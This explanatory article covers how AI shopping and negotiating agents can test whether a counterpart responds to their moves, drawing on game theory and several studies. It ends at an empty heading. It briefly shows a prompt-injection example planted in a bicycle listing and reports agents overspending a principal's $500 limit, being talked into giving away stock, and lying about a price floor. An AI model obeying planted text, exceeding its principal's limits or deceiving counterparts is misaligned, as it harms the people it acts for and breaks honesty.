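# How an AI agent can tell a responsive counterpart from a fixed script before it reciprocates

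## When AI agents meet other software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as opening web pages, sending emails and paying for orders. In 2026 such agents became consumer products that shop, book and bargain for their users. Much of what they bargain with is also software, and only some of it reacts to what the agent does. Before an agent gives something up in the hope of getting something back, it needs to know whether the software it is dealing with will react.

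Suppose an agent wants to buy a second-hand bicycle. The seller's software asks $200 and the agent has offered $150. The agent makes a concession, which is a negotiating move that gives up some of one's own advantage, by raising its offer to $155. A minute later the asking price falls to $190. The software may have lowered the price in response to the higher offer, in which case another $5 may well bring another drop. Or the listing may drop by $10 every hour until somebody buys, and the agent happened to raise its offer just before a scheduled drop. In that case the extra $5 gained the agent nothing, because the price would have fallen anyway. The agent sees the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell from them which one it is in.

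The counterpart is the other party in an exchange, whether a program, a language-model agent or a person acting through software. A counterpart is responsive if its later behavior depends on what the agent does, and a fixed script if it doesn't. The hourly markdown is a fixed script even though its price changes.

### What a personal agent does

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after replying, an agent works in a loop. The language model reads the current state of the task and picks an action, ordinary software performs it, and the model reads the result before picking again. Everything the agent learns about a counterpart arrives this way, including anything the counterpart provides to mislead it. Prompt injection is text from an outside party that a language model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, an instruction buried in the bicycle listing for visiting agents to offer the full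 price would be an attempted prompt injection.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, while the user sets its goals and decides what it may do without asking. A dot can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it access. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December. Dots can now also sign in to websites with stored passwords, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

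OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday jobs that could bring the same dot into contact with both fixed and responsive counterparts. In one, the dot notices an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A refund form that pays out under a written policy reacts to a valid receipt, but no concession will make it pay more. An internet provider that wants to keep a customer might have some room to negotiate.

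Meta released its rival agent, Muse, on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it "proactively helps people meet their goals". It reads the user's email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with the user's card (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). A separate system called Sentinel allows or blocks each action Muse proposes, or sends it to the user for approval (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). In November, Muse began phoning businesses for paying users to make reservations or wait on hold (Bell, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, 2026).

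ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports a social media user's claim that Muse had negotiated a lower internet bill. Even if the claim is true, the provider may have cut the price because Muse bargained well, or it may give the same discount to every caller who asks about leaving. The lower bill alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the one who pays when the agent concedes. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale in which a seller hands its pricing to one agent and a buyer hands its purchasing to another. Each principal sets limits, such as a ceiling on discounts or a cap on spending, but agents do not always keep to such limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an experiment with mid-2025 models in which a buyer wanted to spend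 $500 on an iPhone and the buyer's agent closed the deal at $900.

### What is on the other side

The simplest counterpart is a price interface (a web page or data feed that returns a price on request). The price may change with stock, demand or the date, but these changes usually have nothing to do with the agent making the request.

Customer-service bots may look more responsive than they are because they reply to messages. *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes an illustrative rather than documented case in which a customer's agent queries an invoice with a company's support bot. The bot answers with the refund policy, and the two go back and forth eleven times before the thread ends without a resolution. The example shows how a bot can give fluent and varied replies without changing its position.

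Other agents have something to trade. Companies already use them to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Personal agents can also deal with one another, as they did in Project Deal, a trial marketplace that Anthropic ran with agents on both sides. Some of these agents can trade small concessions, but others give away far too much. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) retells how Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shopkeeping agent into handing over a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. That agent was responsive, but to persuasion rather than to any concession from the buyers.

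Other counterparts react to the fact that the agent is an AI and barely to how it behaves, so behaving well will not help it. ABC News reported that Amazon denied Muse access to its website, with a pop-up message about "unauthorized AI". According to Axios, the restaurant-booking service Resy has said clearly that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

An agent often can't easily tell whether its counterpart is a person or software. An agent that uses the A2A protocol, a common language for agents, publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file with its identity, skills and address, but a phone call comes with no such file. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) revealed that in September Meta was testing Muse calls placed by call-centre workers. One employee wrote that a tester learned only afterwards that the caller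 was human. Even knowing whether the counterpart is human doesn't settle whether it is responsive. A clerk who reads from a sheet and has no authority over the price is effectively a fixed script when haggling, while a program a few lines long can watch every offer and answer it in kind.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model in game theory for deciding whether to give when the return depends on somebody else. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each scores points. The table lists the agent's points first.

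| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T = 5. Two cooperators each get the reward, R = 3, and two defectors each get the punishment, P = 1. A player who cooperates with a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Any numbers work as long as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition makes steady cooperation, which earns the two players a total of 6 points a round, better than taking turns exploiting each other, which earns them 5.

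If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they play repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, so a strategy can base each move on previous ones.

Haggling fits the model imperfectly because offers come in dollars, the parties usually take turns, and either can walk away. But the game shares the feature that matters for the bicycle, which is that giving something up is a loss now and any benefit comes only through what the counterpart does later.

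Five strategies are enough to show the problem. The two right-hand columns give the agent's total over ten rounds if it always cooperates and if it always defects.

| Counterpart's strategy | What it does | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | 0 | 10 |
| Random | Tosses a fair coin in every round | 15 on average | 30 on average |
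| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for ever | 30 | 14 |

Always cooperate, always defect and random are fixed scripts. Their moves don't depend on what the agent did, even though random's moves vary. The agent scores more against all three by defecting. Tit for tat and grim trigger are conditional cooperators, responsive counterparts that cooperate if and only if they meet with cooperation. The agent more than doubles its score against them by cooperating. The two respond differently to a single defection, so an agent that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine ends with 29 points against tit for tat and 5 against grim trigger.

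### Why reciprocity pays, and when it stops paying

Reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who don't. The best-known demonstration of its success is a pair of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and won both times. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won on total points by settling into long runs of mutual cooperation, which earned 3 points a round, while more aggressive programs ended up defecting against each other for 1 point a round.

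Axelrod's explanation, set out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), depends on the chance that the players will meet again. Let w be the probability that each round is followed by another. Against grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates has an expected payoff of 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w). An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected payoff of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well when w is 1/2 or more.

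Against tit for tat, an agent can also defect once, accept the retaliation, and then return to cooperating. This earns it 5 now and 0 in the next round, whereas cooperating throughout would earn 3 now and 3 in the next round, if there is one. Cooperating does at least as well when 3 + 3w ≥ 5, where w is the probability of another round. With these payoffs, cooperation is therefore the agent's best policy against either strategy if w is at least 2/3.

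However, the players must not know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round.

In commerce, how one party treats another can affect their dealings for years. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) with customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw the deeper discounts cut their later orders by 14.8 percent over 28 months. These customers were responsive, but so slowly that a seller who looked only at the next week's sales might have mistaken them for a fixed script. Xie's model gives buyers' agents a similar memory, so offers above a buyer's reference price gradually weaken the relationship and reduce the seller's later sales.

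Against a fixed script all of this lapses. The agent's total is what it scores this round plus whatever comes later, and if the counterpart's later moves will be the same either way, the later part is equally open to the agent whichever move it makes now. It drops out of the comparison. Only today's points are left, where 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, and a longer game doesn't help: w could be 0.99 and the sum would come out the same. Had every program in Axelrod's tournaments been a fixed script, always defect would have won them. (The points count only what the agent itself gets. A generous script may have a principal behind it who bears the loss.)

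### Two ways to be wrong

An agent that mistakes a fixed script for a responsive counterpart can make concessions that gain it nothing. Suppose the bicycle's price really is on a timer, and the agent takes each drop for a reply and raises its offer by $5 in return. Its offer climbs to $160, $165 and $170 while the price falls to $180 and then $170, where they meet at five o'clock. An agent that had stayed at $150 would have bought the bicycle at seven, unless another buyer got there first. The mistake cost the principal $20, and the agent could well report the purchase as a successful negotiation.

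The agent can also refuse to reciprocate with software that would have cooperated. For example, the seller's software might be responsive and drop its price by $10 for every $5 the buyer adds. If the agent decides that a timer triggered the first drop, it waits at $155 for another that never comes. If the principal would have paid up to $200, the agent has lost them a $170 deal that was worth $30 to them. This error is easy to overlook because no receipt records it. Yet stalled talks seem to be common among agents. In simulations of bargaining between them, deadlock was harder to fix than overpayment, according to tianpan.co.

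The study that Stanford HAI describes gives a rough idea of the money at stake. Compared with evenly matched pairs in simulated sales, buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. Those figures include losses from all kinds of bad bargaining, not just from misjudging the counterpart.

An agent could eliminate either error with a fixed rule. If it never conceded, it would never waste money on a concession, but it would lose every deal with a seller who was waiting for it to move. Raising its offer after every price drop would keep those deals, but the agent would also pay $20 too much for each bicycle whose price drops on a timer.

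## What it means for behaviour to depend on yours

The buyer's agent could tell whether the bicycle's price depends on its offers if it could run the same minute twice, raising its offer to $155 the first time and staying at $150 the second. If the price fell to $190 both times, the extra $5 did not cause the drop. No agent can do this, but the comparison gives "responsive" an exact meaning and leads to a numerical measure of it.

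### A measure of dependence

Stop an iterated prisoner's dilemma at any round and call everything that has happened so far the history, h. Now set the agent's move from outside, whatever the agent itself would have chosen, and let the counterpart react in its usual way. The counterpart's dependence, D, is the difference that the agent's move makes to the probability of cooperation in the next round:

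D(h) = P(counterpart cooperates next | do(agent cooperates now), h) − P(counterpart cooperates next | do(agent defects now), h)

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. In *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, an intervention overrides one agent's decision and lets the others respond naturally. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), each agent similarly estimates how taking a different action in the same situation would have changed another agent's next action.

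D can take any value from −1 to 1. For the five strategies it comes out as follows.

| Counterpart's strategy | Chance it cooperates next if the agent cooperates | Chance if the agent defects | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger, before any defection by the agent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger, after a defection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

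Grim trigger shows why the comparison has to hold the history fixed. It cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. From then on its dependence, D, is 0, and the agent might as well be playing against always defect. D describes a counterpart only at a particular moment, because the same program can be responsive in round 5 and a fixed script from round 6.

A record of mutual cooperation doesn't show whether the counterpart's behaviour depends on the agent's. An agent that cooperates for ten rounds gets ten cooperations back whether its counterpart plays always cooperate, tit for tat or grim trigger. These strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and the agent hasn't defected.

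Many counterparts have a D between 0 and 1. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes a player by p, the probability that it cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and q, the probability that it cooperates after the other player has defected. For such a player, D equals r = p − q, whatever the earlier history. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls r "responsiveness". A version of tit for tat that forgives one defection in three has p = 1 and q = 1/3, so its r is 2/3.

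How large r must be depends on the stakes. In Wolfe and Plotkin's version of the game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, which is larger. Suppose the agent cooperates in a share x of the rounds. Over a long game the counterpart then cooperates in a share q + rx, where q would have come anyway and rx is the response. The agent's average payoff per round is

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x

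An agent gives up c for each extra act of cooperation and gets back br, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r is greater than c/b. The payoff is linear in x, so an intermediate amount of cooperation is never better than both extremes. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) derives the same result, that full cooperation is the best reply when r is above this threshold.

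Suppose a favour costs the agent $5 and a favour in return is worth $10 to it, so the threshold c/b is 1/2. If a counterpart does a favour 80% of the time after receiving one, but also 40% of the time after receiving nothing, r is only 0.4. Each favour then costs the agent $5 and brings back an extra $4 on average, so the agent should stop doing them. If another round happens only with probability w, the expected value of the returned favour is multiplied by w, and the condition for doing favours becomes wr > c/b.

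D covers only the next round, which can mislead in two ways. Tit for tat and grim trigger both start with a D of 1, although tit for tat punishes a single defection for one round and grim trigger punishes it for the rest of the game. And tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, has a D of 0 when the agent has cooperated so far, even though it is responsive. One can catch such cases by fixing the agent's conduct for the whole game and comparing the long-run results. *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (2023) does this with agents that form opinions by listening to one another. It holds one agent's belief constant throughout to measure the total effect on the others rather than a passing one.

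### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose a scheduler wakes the buyer's agent every hour, on the hour, and the agent raises its offer by $5 each time. The listing drops by $10 at one minute past. After three hours the log contains three raises, each with a price drop a minute later, and no drop at any other time. Anyone who estimated dependence from the log would get 1 − 0 = 1, the score of tit for tat. But if somebody had stopped the agent from raising its offer at three o'clock, the price would have fallen at a minute past three all the same. The probability of a drop at that moment is 1 with or without the raise, so D is 0. The two programs follow one clock and neither affects the other. (Two copies of the same language model can also make matching moves without either reacting to the other.)

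An agent that reciprocates can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose a script repeatedly cooperates for ten rounds and then defects for ten, while the agent plays tit for tat, copying the script's previous move. Once the pattern repeats, the script cooperates in 8 of the 10 rounds that follow a cooperation by the agent, and in only 2 of the 10 that follow a defection. The difference between these rates gives an apparent dependence of 0.6, but the true dependence is 0 because the script does not respond to the agent's moves.

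A clock determined when the agent cooperated in one example, and the script's last move determined it in the other. When the agent intervenes by choosing its moves freely, it removes that link and the correlation disappears.

### Degrees of responsiveness

The least responsive counterpart does the same thing every time, like a shop with one printed price. A timed counterpart, like a shop that cuts its price every hour, changes on a schedule, but the changes still don't depend on what the agent does.

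A price interface is a less obvious case because it reacts to inputs. The quote changes if the agent asks for two bicycles or for delivery to an island, but not because the agent was generous in the last deal. A counterpart can therefore respond to some differences in the agent's conduct and not to others, and the difference that matters for reciprocity is whether the agent cooperates. A price interface doesn't respond to that difference, so it is a fixed script, as is the refund form that pays out on a valid receipt.

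Tit for tat responds only to the other player's last move. Its full response comes in the next round, so an agent playing against it can see the effect of a mistake and repair it quickly.

Learning counterparts react more slowly. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) describes "learning tit-for-tat", a player whose probability of cooperating shifts towards whatever the other player did last. Suppose the probability starts at 50% and each round moves a tenth of the way towards 100% after a cooperation or towards 0% after a defection. One cooperation raises it to 55% and one defection lowers it to 45%, so D is only 0.1. After ten rounds of cooperation it reaches 83%, compared with 17% after ten defections. An agent that looked only for an immediate response could easily conclude that this counterpart is unresponsive.

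A learner may also change how responsive it is. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 players, each of which kept adjusting its p and q in whatever direction most improved its payoff against all the others. The population ended up always defecting when all players learned at the same speed, but moved to a forgiving form of tit for tat when speeds varied. With varied speeds, slow learners still answered cooperation with cooperation when the population as a whole had stopped forgiving defections, which led to the shift to tit for tat.

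The expression br − c also determines these adjustments, but r now describes the player the learner faces. If a generous agent cooperates whatever happens, its r is 0. A learner that cooperates with it loses c and gets nothing extra back, so the agent's generosity trains the learner to defect.

The most responsive counterparts model the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing moves, and act on that model before the agent has done anything. Jaques and colleagues built a simple version by giving each agent a neural network that predicted what the others would do. Each agent could then simulate moves it had not made and estimate how the others would have responded. A seller's software with this ability might predict that the buyer's agent will raise its offer after every hour of silence, and so stay silent. No single move by the buyer's agent would change the software's behaviour much.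 The agent would have to adopt a different rule, and the software would have to detect the change.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das, Dube and a co-author, 2026) describes 30-round games in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played against the five strategies without being told which one it faced. In one game against always cooperate, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It also defected in most rounds against always defect. Against tit for tat, it learned to cooperate in the rounds where it had identified the strategy correctly. So an agent that always cooperated would have ended up with much the same treatment as one that never did, and only conditional cooperation earned cooperation in return.

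### Four properties that people run together

A counterpart is responsive if its D is anything other than 0, and it reciprocates only if D is positive. A counterpart built on a language model can therefore be unresponsive, and a responsive one may not reciprocate. Even one that reciprocates may not be trustworthy, because trustworthiness concerns promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes it as keeping commitments even when this is to the agent's disadvantage, and avoiding commitments that the agent may be unable to keep. The foundation lists trustworthiness separately from consistency and from altruism, which is a readiness to benefit others even when this leaves the agent materially worse off.

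Four awkward cases show how the properties come apart.

| Counterpart | Built on a language model? | Responsive? | Reciprocating? | Trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-line tit-for-tat program | No | Yes | Yes | It makes no promises |
| A language model with a floor price | Yes | Above the floor | Above the floor, if it answers concessions | Unknown |
| A counterpart that takes more when the agent is kind | Possibly | Yes | No | Unknown |
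| A script whose owner reads the logs each week | No | Only from week to week | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner |

The tit-for-tat program is an ideal partner for reciprocity even though it has no understanding. An agent that dismissed it as "just a script" would lose the cooperation that the program reliably returns. That reliability isn't enough reason to trust the program, since it can't make promises and its owner could replace it overnight.

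Suppose a language model is selling the bicycle and its principal has told it never to go below $170. It may answer each of the agent's concessions with one of its own at $190 and at $180, but it stops at $170, whatever the agent concedes. As with grim trigger, its dependence on the agent's behaviour falls to 0 at a certain point, but the cause is an instruction rather than an earlier defection. If it announces at $180 that it can go no lower, it is lying, even though it has reciprocated at every step.

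A counterpart that takes more when the agent is kind has a negative D. A seller's software, for example, might treat a quick concession as a sign that the buyer has money, and hold firm or raise the price. If a counterpart cooperates 20% of the time after cooperation and 70% of the time after defection, its D is −0.5. If a favour costs the agent $5 and one in return is worth $10, each favour the agent does leaves it $10 worse off on average. It spends $5, and loses another $5 because a favour in return becomes 50 percentage points less likely. Measures of influence that ignore the sign cannot detect this. The one that Jaques and colleagues used measures how far another agent's planned actions shift in any direction, and they acknowledge that one agent may influence another without the two cooperating.

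Whether the script's behaviour depends on the agent's is a matter of whether the counterpart includes the script's owner. The script alone is fixed, but the owner may read on Monday that buyers keep exploiting a discount and remove it, so the two together respond with a delay of up to a week. An agent that will never come back can ignore this, but one that buys from the same shop every week can't, although its influence may be tiny. If the owner looks only at the average over 1,000 customers, each customer's conduct contributes a thousandth of that average.

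### Whether reciprocity needs intentions

Some people would say that the ten-line program doesn't reciprocate, because it means nothing by its moves. They see returning a favour as a response to somebody's goodwill, and a program has none. Experiments show that people care whether there is goodwill behind a move.

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. People were more willing to accept a poor split from a random device than from a person who stood to gain by it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, praise Blount for giving the random device the same spread of offers as the human proposers, but object that only the people who faced human proposers had to make decisions in both roles before learning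 which one they had. They also object that Blount deceived participants in one version, where the experimenters wrote the offers themselves.

Their own experiment, with 112 students in Zurich, avoided both problems. Two players started with 12 points each. The first could give the second up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 away. The second could then send points back or spend points to punish the first player, who lost three points for each one spent. In one version the first player chose their own move, while in the other the experimenter determined it by rolling two dice in front of the second player, with odds copied from what people had chosen in an earlier study.

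When the first player chose to give 6 points, the second sent back 6.55 on average, compared with 1.39 when dice determined the same gift. When 6 points were taken, the first player lost an average of 8.09 points to punishment if they had chosen to take them and 1.43 if the dice had decided. None of the second players behaved entirely selfishly when the first player had chosen, but 30% did when the dice had. Still, 39% of second players rewarded or punished moves the dice had made, so intentions didn't explain everything.

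These results are about motives. The players met only once, so a second player who sent points back could expect nothing in return, and a selfish one would have sent none in either version. An agent deciding whether to concede, by contrast, needs to know what its concession will bring, and for that it only needs to know how the counterpart's behaviour depends on its own. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, r > c/b, has no term for the counterpart's intentions.

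In Falk and colleagues' experiment, first players who gave 6 points ended with 12.55 on average, while those who took 6 ended with 9.91, so giving left them better off. If second players had responded to free choices as weakly as they did to dice rolls, first players would have ended with 7.39 after giving and 16.57 after taking. Second players' beliefs about intentions greatly affected the first player's payoff, but only by changing how strongly second players responded.

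In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) used a counterpart with no intentions. They told people that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer programmed with grim trigger, and explained exactly what it would do. The payoffs were larger than in Axelrod's game, but cooperating throughout was again the better choice when the chance of another round, w, was above 1/2. Among students in the main laboratory group, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when w was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7.

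Only 1% to 3% of participants, depending on the group, made the best choice in every round. In the main student group, 52% cooperated at least once after their own defection had set off the computer's permanent retaliation. By then, D was 0 and cooperating gained them nothing.

*The role of social cognition in decision making* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people played either the ultimatum game or the prisoner's dilemma, supposedly against a person or against a computer that chose at random. The play was identical in both cases, but brain regions involved in thinking about other minds were more active when people believed that they faced a person. This difference doesn't establish that intentions matter in themselves, because a computer that chooses at random has no intentions and its choices also don't depend on the player's. Telling people that the computer played tit for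 tat would have been a better test.

Whether language models have intentions is disputed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the models' cooperative behaviour to patterns from training and the incentives in front of them, not to genuine intentions. The paper still studies "behavioural intention", which it defines as a rule that maps the history of play to the next move. In that limited sense the ten-line program also has an intention, and D is a way of measuring it.

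Intentions still matter to an agent in practice, partly because how people see the agent can affect how they treat it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 3,552 participants and found that people became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. Someone who would return a person's favour may not return the same favour from an agent.

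Knowing why a counterpart returns favours also helps an agent predict what it will do when the stakes change. Grim trigger will do the same thing whether $5 or $500 is at stake, because its code doesn't use the amount. A person or a language model that has returned ten $5 favours might not return a $500 one, since the agent has seen its behaviour depend on the agent's own only for small favours. An attacker could even return the small favours in order to get the large one.

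## Testing a counterpart by varying your own conduct

Always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger behave identically as long as the agent cooperates. If the agent began by thinking the three equally likely, it should still think so after 1,000 rounds of cooperation. Watching can rule out some other counterparts. Always defect differs from these three in the first round, and a random player is extremely unlikely to cooperate 1,000 times in a row.

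To learn more, the agent has to change its own conduct and see whether the counterpart's conduct changes too. A deliberate change made for this purpose is called a probe. Accidental changes sometimes provide the same information, as when a payment arrives late and the counterpart takes it for a defection. But whatever caused the accident may also have affected the counterpart directly. If a network fault delayed both the payment and the counterpart's next delivery, the late delivery wasn't a response to the late payment.

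### How to run the test

The agent first chooses what to vary. The change should do no harm if the counterpart cares about it, so optional extras are a good choice. An agent can pay some invoices a week early and others on the due date, but it shouldn't pay any of them late. The agent must also vary the kind of conduct it wants returned. Varying the warmth of its messages is easy, but a customer-service bot that answers warmth with warmth may still never change its position on a refund.

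Next, the agent chooses at random when to make the change, for example by tossing a coin before each round. The tosses don't depend on a shared clock or on the counterpart's last move, so a script could match the agent's favours only by chance, and the agent can calculate the probability of that. Suppose the agent does favours in five rounds out of ten, and the counterpart cooperates in exactly those five. There are 252 ways to pick five rounds out of ten, so a script with five cooperative moves already planned would match the agent's choices with probability 1 in 252. This kind of reasoning, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1930s, requires no theory of how the counterpart makes its decisions.

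The agent then takes the counterpart's rate of cooperation after a favour and subtracts its rate after no favour. The difference estimates the counterpart's dependence, D, averaged over the histories that came up.

To turn the replies into odds, the agent needs two descriptions of the counterpart, one as responsive and one as a fixed script. After each round it divides the probability of the reply under the first description by its probability under the second, and multiplies the odds of responsiveness by the result. It stops when the odds reach a threshold it set in advance, such as 20 to 1 either way. If the agent starts from even odds and the counterpart is the script it described, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 to 1 in favour of responsiveness is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. An agent that stopped once the difference between the two rates looked large would lack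 this protection, because given enough rounds a chance difference will look large at some point.

### How many rounds it takes

Suppose a responsive counterpart concedes with probability 0.8 when the agent concedes and 0.3 when the agent does not. The alternative is a script that concedes with probability 0.55 whatever the agent does. The agent concedes in half the rounds, chosen at random.

| What happens in the round | Probability if responsive | Probability if a script | Odds of responsiveness multiply by |
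|---|---|---|---|
| Agent concedes, counterpart concedes | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Agent concedes, counterpart doesn't | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Agent holds firm, counterpart concedes | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Agent holds firm, counterpart doesn't | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.56 |

The best evidence that a counterpart is responsive comes from rounds in which neither party gives anything. An agent loses this evidence if it remembers only the rounds in which its generosity was returned.

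Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and natural logarithms measure the evidence in units called nats. If the counterpart is responsive, a round yields an average of 0.138 nats with a concession and 0.127 without one, or about 0.13 overall. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so reaching them takes about 23 rounds. If the counterpart is the script, each round yields about 0.15 nats in the other direction, and the agent needs about 20 rounds. Single tests vary a lot around these averages. After 23 rounds with a responsive counterpart, the odds still favour the script about one time in ten.

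The script in this example is the hardest constant-rate script to detect because it concedes as often overall as the responsive counterpart, in 55 of every 100 rounds, and differs only in timing. It is the hardest only because the agent varies its own conduct. If the agent conceded every time, the responsive counterpart would concede in 80% of rounds, and no number of rounds would distinguish it from a script that conceded at a fixed rate of 80%.

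Weak dependence takes far longer to detect, because halving D roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. If the responsive counterpart conceded with probability 0.6 after a concession and 0.5 otherwise, the agent would need almost 600 rounds. Missing such a counterpart often matters little. If its reply depends only on the agent's last move, D is 0.1, and the agent gains by conceding only when a concession from the counterpart is worth more than ten times what the agent gives up by making one.

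### What a probe costs

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the most generous move, so an agent that has always cooperated can probe only by defecting. To see how a defection affects the agent's score, suppose that each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before it. Steady mutual cooperation, at 3 points a round, is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points.

An agent that always cooperates with tit for tat gets 30 points. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5 points now, 0 in the next round when the counterpart retaliates, and 0.9² × 30 = 24.3 from the steady cooperation that follows. The total is 29.3, so the probe lowers its total by 0.7 points. Against grim trigger, the agent also gets 5 points now, but the best it can do afterwards is to keep defecting for 1 point a round, worth 9 after discounting. Its total is 14, so the same probe lowers its total by 16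 points. Against always cooperate, a self-interested agent that keeps defecting gets 50 points, 20 more than it would by cooperating, and whoever is behind the counterpart is worse off.

These figures slightly overstate the probe's value, because they assume that the agent knows what to do next. Tit for tat and grim trigger both respond to the defection by defecting, and they differ only from the following round. An agent that tries to restore cooperation loses two rounds to grim trigger before it sees that the attempt has failed, and ends with 12.3 points. If it waits a round to see whether its counterpart is always cooperate, it gets 48.2 points against that strategy instead of 50. When the three strategies are equally likely, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. Whether the probe is worth making therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent thinks always cooperate or grim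 trigger is more likely.

Probing out of mutual defection risks far fewer points. An agent that cooperates for two rounds loses 1.9 points if the counterpart always defects. If the counterpart plays tit for tat, the two settle into cooperation and the agent's total rises from 10 to 27. The probe raises the agent's expected total if the chance of tit for tat is above about 10%.

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch built this kind of calculation into software agents in the 1990s. They treated the opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. Tit for tat has a cooperating state and a defecting state, and can move between them in either direction. Grim trigger has the same two states but can never leave the defecting one. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel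 and Markovitch, 1996) gives an algorithm that infers the opponent's automaton from its responses to the agent's moves. An agent that always does the same thing may never trigger some of the opponent's states, so it also needs to explore by trying different moves. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) reports experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma in which exploration could significantly improve the results of an agent that learns such models.

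However, exploring blindly can set off grim trigger. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, therefore had the agent keep several possible models of the opponent, each with a probability. The agent looked ahead and valued each action for both its long-run payoff and what it would reveal about the opponent. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Carmel and Markovitch found that this lookahead did better than other ways of exploring. But lookahead can protect the agent only from dangers among its models, so an agent that has never considered grim trigger will expect a defection to lose it 0.7 points.

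### What no test can guarantee

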